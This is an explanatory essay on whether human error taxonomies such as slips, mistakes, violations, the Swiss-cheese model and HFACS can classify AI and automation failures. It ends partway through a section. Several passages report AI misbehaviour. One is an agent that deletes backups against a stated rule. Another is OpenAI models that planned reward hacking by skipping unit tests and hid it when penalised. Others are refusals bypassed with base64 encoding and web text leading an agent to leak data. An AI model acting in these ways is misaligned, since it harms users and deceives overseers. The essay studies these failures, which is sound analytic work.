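# Human error taxonomies applied to classifying AI failures

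## What are slips, mistakes and the Swiss-cheese model?

A human error taxonomy sorts the things people get wrong into kinds. Psychologists and safety engineers built the best-known schemes from the 1970s onwards, mostly to explain accidents in aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and hospitals. These schemes separate slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Some also describe how an accident happens, with a hazard getting past several layers of defence because each layer has a hole in it. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021) points out that these models were a basic part of training for many people in safety-critical industries.

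People now use the same vocabulary for artificial intelligence. They say a chatbot "hallucinates" or a coding assistant is "lazy", and safety researchers compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. These words imply that whatever made the error had, for example, an intention, a memory or a rule it knew about. Those assumptions are safe enough for pilots and nurses, but they need checking for software.

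A category of error can be useful because coders agree on which cases belong in it, because it helps predict further failures, or because it points to a remedy. Coders are the people who read reports of failures and assign each one to a category. A category can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, two investigators might readily agree that a technician was careless and still have no remedy to suggest to the engineers.

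### Four questions about an error

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended". In his example, he means to stop at the fish shop on the drive back from the university. The route is almost the same as his usual route home, so unless he has the detour in mind when he reaches the turning, he drives past it out of habit. This is a slip because he failed to carry out a good plan. If he had driven to the shop as planned and found it closed, the error would have been a mistake, because the plan itself was wrong.

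James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, turned this distinction into a series of questions in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. The first three questions below are his, and the fourth covers violations, which he treats separately.

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, Reason calls the event an involuntary action, and it does not count as an error.
2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip (the execution failed) or a lapse (memory failed, so that the person left out a step or forgot the intention).
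3. Was the plan adequate? If the action went as planned and still missed its goal because the plan was wrong, it was a mistake.
4. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, it was a violation, whether or not they meant any harm.

A pilot who has just landed and means to raise the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed, but raises the landing gear instead has made a slip. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) recounts that pilots frequently did this on some older aircraft, where the two controls closely resembled each other. A pilot who forgets to lower the gear before landing has had a lapse. One who misdiagnoses an engine problem and then carries out the wrong emergency procedure perfectly has made a mistake. A pilot with permission for visual flight only who knowingly flies into cloud has committed a violation, even if everyone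 arrives safely.

The fourth question overlaps with the others. Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation, and people often break rules for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

None of the questions is about damage. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible outcome must have been caused by a terrible blunder. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at a reactor's controls can help cause a disaster. So a cause taxonomy, which sorts failures by why they happened, will group the same events differently from a harm taxonomy, which sorts them by the damage they did.

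The questions depend on knowing what the person had in mind. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, and for those he tried to record what the person had been thinking. He explained the incidents with schemas, organised units of memory that control pieces of a familiar action. An intention activates a set of schemas, and each one fires when the situation matches its conditions well enough. A person can misread the situation from the start, as when someone types a command into a text editor that is expecting text (a mode error). A stronger habit can take over, as on the drive home (a capture error), or the right schema can fire at the wrong moment. Even with people's accounts of what they had been thinking, Norman found that many slips fitted more than one of his categories. For example, one man picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in",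 which could have been a mode error or a capture error.

Omissions are harder to classify because a missing step looks the same to an observer whatever the cause. Reason lists four stages at which a step can be lost: the person never planned it, planned it but forgot, left it out while acting, or failed to notice it was missing when checking. People classifying errors therefore rely heavily on what the person can tell them afterwards, and researchers disagree about whether anything in a machine could replace that account.

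### Skill, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, divided performance into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour (SRK), according to how much thinking it takes. According to De Montfort University's *Types of Error*, skill-based behaviour consists of very well-learned routines that run without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a situation and applying a stored rule of the form "if X, do Y". In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to work out what is going on, set a goal and plan. The levels interact, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. A published summary of the original paper, *Rasmussen (1983)*, quotes his warning that the boundary between skill and rule is "not quite distinct", since it moves with training and attention. A rough test for rule-based behaviour is whether people can put the rule they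 followed into words.

Reason combined these levels with his own error types in the Generic Error-Modelling System, or GEMS. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, while mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. SKYbrary's *Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS)*, an article on an aviation safety site, presents this division of mistakes as one of the main benefits of combining the schemes. In Reason's hospital examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment, not knowing that kidney patients need one, has made a knowledge-based mistake. Both kidney patients could receive a harmful dose, but only the junior doctor needs to learn that the adjustment exists.

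People make rule-based mistakes when they misapply a good rule, apply a bad one, or fail to apply a good one. A family doctor misapplies a good rule by diagnosing flu in a feverish child during a flu epidemic when the child has meningitis. The technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster applied a bad rule by habitually bending old wires back instead of removing them.

GEMS can also help predict errors. Absent-minded slips mostly happen during routine tasks in familiar surroundings, when something has captured the person's attention or when the plan or setting has changed. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of them are "strong habit intrusions", which Norman calls capture errors. In 1982, a Welsh bus driver who normally drove a single-decker on his route tried to take a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. Reason's general rule is that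 when a mental process lacks some of what it needs, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and roughly right for the context. Investigators can use this rule to predict which wrong action to expect, but it is much less useful for predicting when the error will happen.

### The Swiss-cheese model

The categories above describe a single act by one person. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argued that such acts are rarely the main cause of accidents in well-defended technologies. He separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations by front-line staff that do immediate harm. Designers, managers and maintenance crews create latent failures long before an accident, and these lie dormant until something triggers them.

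One of Reason's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Leaving the doors open was the active failure. The crew was overworked and understaffed, and management was pressing it to meet a tight schedule for docking at Dover. The ship was also riding nose-down because of an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock. Reason argued that each such factor is necessary but not sufficient. He supported this with an analysis of 180 significant events in the American nuclear industry, which found 387 root causes. At least 92 per cent of the causes were human-made, but operators had initiated only about 8 per cent.

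Reason (2000) presents the Swiss-cheese model in *Human error*, a short article for doctors. Each defence, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon or a checklist, is a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. Active failures make some of the holes. Latent conditions make the rest, either by leaving a lasting weakness in a defence or by producing the fatigue and time pressure under which people err. Reason had earlier called these conditions latent "failures", and he pointed out that the decision behind one need not have been mistaken.

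Reason also compared active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one at a time, but more will come, so he thought it better to drain the swamp of latent conditions that produces them. This assumes that someone can find those conditions in advance. In 1990, he had compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the human body, which combine with outside factors such as stress to cause disease. He called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and said it would fail if investigators could identify the pathogens only after a particular accident. It needed general indicators that could be measured beforehand and had a demonstrated link to accident rates. Critics have since questioned how much the model explains.

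### From cheese to checklist

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, objected that Reason never defined the holes in his model, a drawback for accident investigators. They developed HFACS to define them. It began as a list drawn from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. The first published version had 17 categories, and a later one added two for the environment, making 19 on four levels.

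| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
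| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process |

The top row mostly renames Reason's categories. Skill-based errors include slips, lapses and poor flying technique, and decision errors are his mistakes. The row adds perceptual errors, in which a pilot misjudges height or speed because the senses have little information, for instance at night. A routine violation is habitual and the authorities tolerate it, like driving at 64 mph in a 55 mph zone. An exceptional violation is out of character and nobody condones it. "Crew resource management" means communication and coordination among the people involved in a flight.

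An accident usually receives several codes. In 1972 an airliner crashed at night in the Florida Everglades while its crew worked on a burnt-out indicator light. Someone had inadvertently disconnected the control that held the altitude, and nobody was watching the instruments. The crew's fixation on the light is a skill-based error. Their failure to leave one person flying the aircraft falls under crew resource management, one level down in the taxonomy.

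Shappell and colleagues later applied HFACS to 1,020 American commercial accidents from 1990 to 2002, all involving an error by aircrew or supervisors. They found at least one skill-based error in 56.5 per cent of the accidents, a decision error in 36.7 per cent, a violation in 23.1 per cent and a perceptual error in 6.5 per cent. They recorded few factors at the two upper levels of management. The most common organisational category, operational process, appeared in 4.9 per cent of accidents, and "failure to correct a known problem" did not appear at all.

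That result is odd for a scheme based on the Swiss-cheese model. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, had found the same scarcity in a smaller sample and offered two explanations. Management may matter less in commercial flying than Reason thought, or investigators may seldom look for its part in an accident. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because in both studies the coders classified only the causes that the official investigation had already listed.

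### What the categories were for

Researchers sorted errors into kinds because different kinds need different fixes. Telling a pilot who slipped to try harder achieves little, because the pilot already intended the right thing. Making the flap control look and feel different from the landing gear control does more. Reason cites British railway studies that offer some evidence for this approach. A small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal, which suggests that badly placed or hard-to-see signals were to blame more than bad drivers.

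Mistakes call for training or better information, since the person followed the plan correctly but the plan was wrong. Violations call for a change in incentives and culture. Shappell and Wiegmann almost build this into their definition of a routine violation, saying that an investigator who finds one must look further up the supervisory chain for whoever is failing to enforce the rule.

It is less clear how well matching remedies to error types works in practice. Airlines and regulators spent heavily in the 1990s on training crews in coordination and decision-making, but Wiegmann and Shappell found that the share of accidents involving those failures stayed about the same. Over the thirteen years of the later study, the proportions of the different error types also stayed roughly flat, apart from a slight rise in violations. This is weak evidence against matching, because the programmes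 of the period rarely targeted a specific error type, but it leaves the benefit largely undemonstrated in aviation.

### Measuring whether coders agree

Agreement between coders is the easiest of the three tests to put a number on. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

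A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 failures into slips and mistakes. They both choose "slip" for 50 and "mistake" for 30, and they disagree on the other 20, with each coder choosing "slip" for ten of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder used "slip" 60 times and "mistake" 40 times, so if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

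The correction matters most when one category dominates. Suppose instead that both coders say "slip" in 80 cases, never agree on "mistake", and again disagree on the other 20, ten each way. They still agree on 80 per cent of cases, but each has now used "slip" 90 times, so chance agreement is 82 per cent and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

For HFACS, Wiegmann and Shappell reported a kappa of 0.71 between a psychologist and a pilot who coded 319 causal factors from 119 accidents, which is "good" by the convention they used. Earlier studies of military accidents had found higher agreement, perhaps because those coders had much more detailed files. Shappell and colleagues reported agreement of more than 85 per cent among pilots with about 16 hours of training in the scheme, but this is a raw percentage and can't be compared with a kappa. They also merged routine and exceptional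 violations, because most reports lacked the detail to tell them apart. All these coders classified causes that an investigator had already identified, which is easier than starting from the raw record of an event.

### How a language model produces text

A language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling program then picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08. About one run in twelve will then name Sydney, even though the model and the question are the same. Operators can adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5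 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which reduces the probability of "Sydney" to below 1 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token. This removes the random variation, but if the most likely token is wrong, the answer will be wrong every time.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, passes it inputs, detects tool requests in its output, runs the tools and feeds back the results. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the fault may lie in what the model wrote or in a scaffold that had cut an earlier instruction out of the input. Many models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. A trace resembles the testimony Norman collected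 from people who had, for example, just thrown a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. But the model produces the trace by the same sampling as the rest of its output, and the trace may not reflect what produced the answer.

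## Can a machine make a slip, a mistake or a violation?

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to free up disk space by deleting old log files, and tells it not to touch the backups. The backups are in a folder called "archive", next to another called "archive-logs", and the agent deletes "archive". A human technician who did this may have meant to type "archive-logs" and left off the ending, which is a slip, or meant to look inside the folder before deleting it and forgotten, which is a lapse. They may have wrongly concluded that "archive" held old logs as well, which is a mistake. Or they may have known the folder held the backups and deleted it anyway because the disk was full and the job was due, which is a violation.

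The damage is the same each time, but the explanations differ in what the technician had in mind. A slip requires an intention distinct enough from the action that the two can fail to match. A lapse also requires a memory that held the intention for a while and then lost it. A mistake requires a plan and beliefs that made the plan look adequate. A violation requires the most, because the technician must have known the rule, seen that it applied, been able to follow it and chosen not to.

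### Three possible answers

One answer is that the words apply to AI literally. An agent that writes "I will delete archive-logs" and then deletes "archive" has failed to do what it intended, so it has made a slip. Norman had to ask people afterwards what they had meant to do, whereas an agent's plan is in the log before the action happens. The plan is also part of the model's input when it writes the command, so it can help cause the action, though it may not be the whole cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also warns against taking a trace at face value.

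Literal slips also need a gap between intending and acting. In people, habit can take over in that gap, but a language model writes the plan and the command by the same process. The action can still differ from the plan if the sampling program picks an improbable token, or if the scaffold runs a correct command in the wrong folder. But it would be odd to call either of these a slip by the model, since the model didn't pick the token or run the command. A better candidate is a command that is very common in the training data and displaces the rarer one in the plan, much as Norman's usual route home displaced the detour to the fish shop. Experimenters can look for something like this by checking whether a model had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one.

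Another answer treats the categories as functional descriptions. On this reading, an "intention" is whatever the system steers towards in its later steps, such as a written plan or a goal that the scaffold keeps in the input. A thermostat has a target temperature in this sense, though nobody thinks it wants the room to be warm. If the plan named the right folder and the command named the wrong one, coders can record a slip without taking a view on whether machines have minds.

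Classifying the action is difficult because it can be judged against several standards. Suppose the agent misread the request, planned to delete "archive" and did exactly that. It made no error by the standard of its own plan, but it made a mistake by the standard of the user's request. If the developer had promised that the agent would ask before deleting anything, the agent also failed to meet the developer's specification. Two coders who use different standards will choose different categories, even if they agree on every fact in the log.

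The remaining answer is that the categories do not apply to machines, because only people err, and machines either break or do what someone built them to do. Philosophers of software have developed this view in the most detail.

### Whose intention sets the standard?

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) begins with two ways an ordinary artefact can malfunction. It dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with some missing teeth. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats when turned on. In both cases the standard comes from the specification and design, so it belongs to the artefact's makers.

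A dysfunctioning starter motor is worse than other motors of the same model. Copies of a program do not wear out and all contain the same instructions, so one copy can't be worse than the rest unless the hardware is at fault. If every copy gives the wrong answer, the design is wrong, though the program may be carrying it out perfectly. Floridi and colleagues attribute design errors to the producer. They conclude that software cannot dysfunction at all, and that a type of software can misfunction only under narrow conditions. On this view, someone other than the agent that deleted the backups made the error.

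De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument rests on assumptions about software and its creators, including one they call "complete control". They also point out that the argument would give software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have.

Whatever its merits for ordinary programs, the idea of complete control poorly describes how developers make language models. They choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes a rule for how the model will handle a folder called "archive". Developers can also struggle to explain a change in behaviour afterwards. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. It is still fair to hold the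 company responsible for such an error, but saying "the design was wrong" gives an engineer very little idea of what to change.

The idea of an avoidable side effect transfers better. Floridi and colleagues do not count a petrol car's exhaust as a misfunction, because burning petrol produces it, but they expect that view to change as clean cars become available at similar cost. By the same reasoning, invented citations would be a regrettable feature of language models until a comparable model stopped producing them, and a misfunction from then on. We can apply this standard without a theory about the machine's intentions.

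Fresco and Primiero argue that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, covers only one type of miscomputation. Errors can enter a computing system at several levels of its design and implementation. In *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems*, Primiero sorts such errors using terms that psychologists also use, but he defines them differently. He defines an information system as having a goal and a procedure for reaching it. A mistake is an error in describing or designing the problem. A failure is an error in the procedure's rules or in its access to resources, as when a program needs a database that it has no permission to read. A slip is an inefficient or inelegant use of rules that suit the goal, such as taking redundant steps.

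One of Primiero's examples is a function that should test whether a number is a multiple of three but instead tests whether it is divisible by two. The code is valid and runs without raising an error, so Primiero classifies the error as a mistake in the design. If the programmer meant to type 3 and hit 2, the error is also a slip in Norman's sense. The same wrong character is then a slip by the programmer and a mistake in the system, even though the program runs exactly as written.

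Primiero sets aside errors that come from attention problems, memory problems and deception, although he thinks some memory errors might reappear as storage faults. This removes most of what psychologists mean by a lapse, and much of what they mean by a violation. He defines the remaining errors exactly enough to write algorithms that detect and resolve them, and to check those algorithms with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. Few human error schemes could be that consistent. But this consistency depends on a formal statement of the goal, which a request to free up some disk space does not provide.

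### Sorting the failures of automation

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have a more practical reason to classify machine failures, since they need realistic failures for their experiments. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2023) argued that definitions of "automation failure" had been too narrow or too broad for this purpose. They reviewed three aviation events and proposed a taxonomy.

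Its categories of automation-induced failure are elementary failures, in which a single component or function stops working; systemic failures, in which parts of the automation interact badly; and breakdowns in human-automation interaction, such as when the system enters a mode its operators do not expect. Systemic failures include cases where an automatic system hides a fault by compensating for it. The scheme attributes slips only to people and organisations, and puts them in a separate class with misconceptions. That class includes accidentally switching off the automation, as someone did before the Everglades crash, but also inadequate training, which is not a slip in Norman's sense.

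The journal published fifteen commentaries, and several objected to that boundary. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke argued that human slips may originate in the automation. Drivers may misunderstand a Tesla because of how the company designed its "auto pilot", or because training cannot keep up with software updates.

She also described an experiment in which three-person teams operated a simulated drone and took reconnaissance photographs. In some trials the location display failed. In others an artificial teammate, played by a person, failed, for instance by not understanding a message. Teams worked around the broken display by passing each other the information they needed. When the artificial teammate failed, they mostly repeated the request, and in many cases gave up on the photograph. Some participants thought they must be at fault,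 because the AI ought to know the task better than they did. So what people believe about a machine can affect how well they recover from its errors, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asked who decides that a system has failed: the organisation's evaluators, the courts or society at large. She worried that the labels would influence who gets blamed. A term like "automation failure" directs investigators to the technology, and "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator, while an organisation that skipped testing may escape attention. She proposed labels that can overlap. An operator's unfamiliarity with the system because of poor training could then be classed under both human slips and interaction breakdowns, which might bring together the people responsible for each.

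Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought that human factors specialists should concentrate instead on how the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing and when it is nearing its limits. Other commentators complained that the taxonomy did not separate causes from effects, and pointed out that there was no evidence that operators responded differently to its different kinds of failure.

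In their reply, the two authors conceded the point about evidence and said they were running simulator studies to look for such differences. They reworded some entries to avoid suggesting that operators were to blame. On most other points, they answered that critics were judging the taxonomy by purposes it was never meant to serve, such as modelling causes or designing interfaces. They were also wary of broadening it until every bad outcome counted as an automation failure, because researchers could then no longer agree on what they were studying.

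This is a reasonable defence of a tool for planning experiments, and the scheme has already helped with that. A review of driving research used it to sort 93 automation failures and found that about 88 per cent were interaction breakdowns. Only two studies used systemic failures, which suggests that experimenters have neglected them. The review does not show that two coders would sort the failures the same way, and the scheme's creators acknowledge that it can't yet predict how people will cope.

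### Rasmussen's levels on the flight deck

Of the commentaries, *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) most directly applies a human scheme to machines. It uses Rasmussen's skill, rule and knowledge levels to describe the automation itself. Sensors and continuous controllers, such as an autopilot holding a course, correspond to the skill level, while logic that starts a routine when certain conditions are met corresponds to the rule level.

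Their main example is MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. It acted when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for several seconds, and repeated this while the conditions lasted. In the Lion Air crash of 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019, a faulty sensor reported a high angle while the aircraft was climbing normally. Once the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot was off, all three conditions were met and MCAS pushed the nose down.

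Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the same signals who knows what MCAS is for and how aircraft fly. That person would notice that, according to the signals, the plane had been stalling throughout a successful take-off and climb. They would conclude that the sensor was broken and leave the trim alone. MCAS had the rule but no way to check whether it made sense. Boeing's repair added conditions to the rule, so the software now also checks that two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and that it has not already acted during the same event.

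From this comparison they derive four classes of failure, and the MAX accidents fit all of them:

- Basic failures are faults in the equipment, here the broken sensor. They correspond to skill-based errors.
- Design-induced failures happen when equipment works as built but its designers had a different goal from the user's or did not foresee the situation. MCAS followed its rule in a situation where the rule was wrong.
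- Coordination failures arise when operators cannot see, understand or override what the automation is doing. The angle reading that triggered MCAS did not appear on the pilots' instruments.
- Systemic failures come from several functions interacting. The same sensor fed the captain's altitude and speed displays and the stall warning, so the pilots faced a burst of conflicting alarms. Boeing had expected them to recognise the problem and use a standard checklist.

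One accident can belong to all four classes, so a coder who had to choose one would do so more or less arbitrarily. The classes are more useful for finding remedies, since each suggests a different one: a better sensor, a better rule, a clearer display, or fewer functions depending on one source of data. The link to Rasmussen is weaker than it looks. Skraaning and Jamieson noted in their reply that basic and design-induced failures match his skill and rule levels, but coordination and systemic failures do not clearly match any level.

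In this scheme, automation succeeds if operators keep "meaningful control", a real possibility of steering the outcome towards their goals, and fails if it prevents that. The machine needs no intention of its own because the standard comes from people.

Van Paassen and colleagues include no class for knowledge-based errors by the machine because they hold that no current AI works at that level. They write that AI is "by no means really 'aware' of the context, environment and goals". That claim was defensible in early 2024 for the aircraft systems and self-driving cars they had in mind, but it is much harder to defend for agents built on language models. They describe knowledge-based reasoning as keeping a model of the state of the world, updating it with new data, comparing it with the goal, and planning by considering what each possible action would do. A coding agent of 2025 or 2026 does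 something that fits this description whenever it reads an error message, revises its account of what is wrong and tries a different repair. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning trace contained a strategy for cheating an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, the small checks that show whether a piece of code works. No designer wrote that strategy as a rule for the agent to follow.

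A language model given the flight data and a description of MCAS could very likely write out the same inference about the broken sensor, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should let it act on that inference in flight.

The claim now rests only on the word "aware". Agents now carry out the steps in the paper's own description of knowledge-based behaviour, sometimes badly, so they can make knowledge-based mistakes in the functional sense. If such behaviour also requires awareness, no log of an agent's behaviour will show whether the agent meets that requirement.

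The boundaries between levels are harder to draw. Asking for the rule is a rough test for people, but it does not help with a language model, which can state a rule for almost anything it does, including rules that played no part in producing the answer. A repair that an agent seems to have worked out from scratch may also closely follow one in its training data. Two coders could therefore agree that an agent planned badly and still disagree about whether the mistake was rule-based or knowledge-based.

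### Cognitive errors without a mind

Ezell and colleagues designed their scheme for agents from the start, but borrowed from HFACS and other methods for investigating human error. They trace an incident to three kinds of cause. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, learning method, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and are the most immediate cause of the harm.

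There are four kinds of cognitive error, one for each of four steps that the agent repeats in a cycle. The paper illustrates them with a coding assistant that has to add payments through Stripe, an online payment company, to a web application. The last column below, which is not part of the paper's scheme, gives Reason's closest category.

| Step | What goes wrong in the payment task | Closest human category |
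|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooks an endpoint (an address where the program accepts requests) that already exists, and plans a duplicate | Mistake, from missing information |
| Understanding | It does not grasp what a subscription is, so it fails to realise that the code must bill customers repeatedly | Mistake |
| Decision-making | It builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer ready-made one | Mistake |
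| Action execution | It leaves out proper error handling while writing the code | Slip, lapse or mistake |

Most of these are mistakes, so the scheme distinguishes more kinds of mistake than Reason's does, but fewer kinds of execution failure. For example, the agent may never have planned the missing error handling, or may have planned it and then dropped it, and Reason would put these in different categories. The agent's log may help distinguish them. If "add error handling" appears in the written plan but nowhere in the code, an investigator has at least some evidence of a lapse.

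Ezell and colleagues say that cognitive errors are observable flaws in output or behaviour, and they do not assume that agents have human-like cognition. They treat the errors as "an analytic category", useful for suggesting hypotheses "without implying a human-like mental state". On this functional view, "the agent overlooked the endpoint" means that the endpoint was in the code the agent could inspect but did not affect its behaviour.

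Such descriptions can support predictions. Some models refused a harmful request in plain English but complied when the user encoded it in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The paper treats this as a failure of understanding, because the model did not recognise the encoded text as the same request. If that is right, models should also have trouble with other inputs that look different but mean the same thing, a prediction that the label "a bad output" would not have suggested. In evaluations in several languages, models have succeeded at a task in English and failed at it in another language, which fits the prediction.

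The scheme also points to remedies, often several for the same failure. If malicious text on a web page leads an agent to send out private data, the developer can improve input filtering, and whoever deploys the agent can block untrustworthy sites. The scheme's weak point is that analysts may classify the same failure differently. The paper accepts that a badly specified reward, the signal used to reinforce behavior in training, could count as a system factor, a contextual factor or both, and advises analysts to use whichever label best suggests a fix. That is sensible advice for an investigator working alone, but it will lower agreement between investigators. The paper reports no trial in which different people independently classified the same incidents.

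### When an agent breaks a stated rule

None of these schemes has a category for violations by the machine. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's attempt to manipulate a user into buying something as a failure to perform a cognitive function properly, just like overlooking a file. They classify putting a user's request ahead of the developer's instructions as a decision-making error. This avoids any claim about what the agent chose, but it groups an agent that misunderstood a rule with one that worked around it.

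In the case of the backups, an investigator can examine several explanations without asking whether the agent chose to break the rule. The scaffold may have cut the rule from a long input, so the model never received it. Or the model may have received the rule but wrongly concluded that "archive" held only logs, which is a mistake. The agent may also have had conflicting instructions, such as a user's demand for 50 gigabytes of free space no matter what and a system prompt that protected the backups. Some developers train models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the system prompt outranks the user. Without such a ranking, the agent had to break one of the instructions, and calling that a violation makes little sense.

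Suppose none of this applies. The rule was in the input, the agent wrote in its trace that "archive" contains the backups, nothing else required their deletion, and the agent deleted them. To be a literal violation, the deletion must still have been a choice, and the trace is imperfect evidence of that. Investigators can learn more by rerunning the task with and without the rule, which is one reason Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact model version and settings. If the agent deletes the folder just as often without the rule, the rule probably made no difference, and the case looks more like a failure of observation. If adding the rule makes the agent delete the folder by a less obvious route or leave the deletion out of its report, the agent clearly registered the rule. This comparison takes many runs because sampling makes each one different.

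Machines that watch people have a similar problem. In *OntoPret*, Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) built a formal scheme to help robots interpret the behaviour of human co-workers. They say it is crucial for a robot to know whether someone who departs from a procedure has slipped or deliberately taken a shortcut. Their scheme compares what a person does with what others expect of someone in that role. This comparison is enough to identify a deviation, but showing that the deviation was deliberate takes further evidence, as it does for an AI agent.

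For an engineer, a functional definition of a violation is probably enough: the rule reached the model, the model's behaviour was sensitive to it, and the agent could have complied but did not. Distinguishing violations from misreadings is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Clearer wording may help an agent that misread a rule, but it is unlikely to help one that represents the rule correctly and works around it. That agent needs tighter permissions or different training.

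The human category of routine violation, the habitual kind that supervisors tolerate, is useful for classifying some AI failures. When an agent skips unit tests and the scoring program still awards a pass, training rewards the shortcut, and the developer is like the tolerant supervisor. Calling the behaviour the agent's violation should not end the inquiry, as Chiou feared such labels could.

The unit-test case is also unclear, because everyone involved may have taken the rule for granted without stating it. Skipping the tests is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not want. It is a violation only if a rule forbade it and the agent had access to that rule in some sense. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI's models reasoned about reward hacking in their traces before doing it, which is about the best evidence of deliberateness that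 a log can contain. But in the same research, heavily penalising models for such reasoning could lead them to hide the behaviour. Developers who train against these traces may therefore lose the evidence they need to distinguish a violation from a mistake.

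## Can experiments tell a model's slips from its mistakes?

After an agent deletes the wrong folder, an engineer can restore the backups and run the same task a hundred times, which nobody can do with a pilot. Experimenters can therefore define error types by how a model behaves under test, without deciding whether it intended anything. On this approach, an error is slip-like if the model can produce or recognise the right answer when conditions change a little, and mistake-like if it keeps giving the wrong answer however the question is worded. Lapses count as slip-like because the model had the answer and failed to use it.

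The definition relies on an old distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has competence and performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction: they doubt that a good score proves competence, but readily take a bad score as proof that it is missing. They describe three things that can hold performance down:

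- The test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank asked models which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" was the better sentence, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model can run extra rounds of internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With a few rounds it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks".
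- Another process may interfere. Small networks learning a kind of clock arithmetic had already formed a general method, but memorised answers kept getting in the way until later training removed them.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case like Hu and Frank's, in which a model cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but gives the right completion a higher probability.

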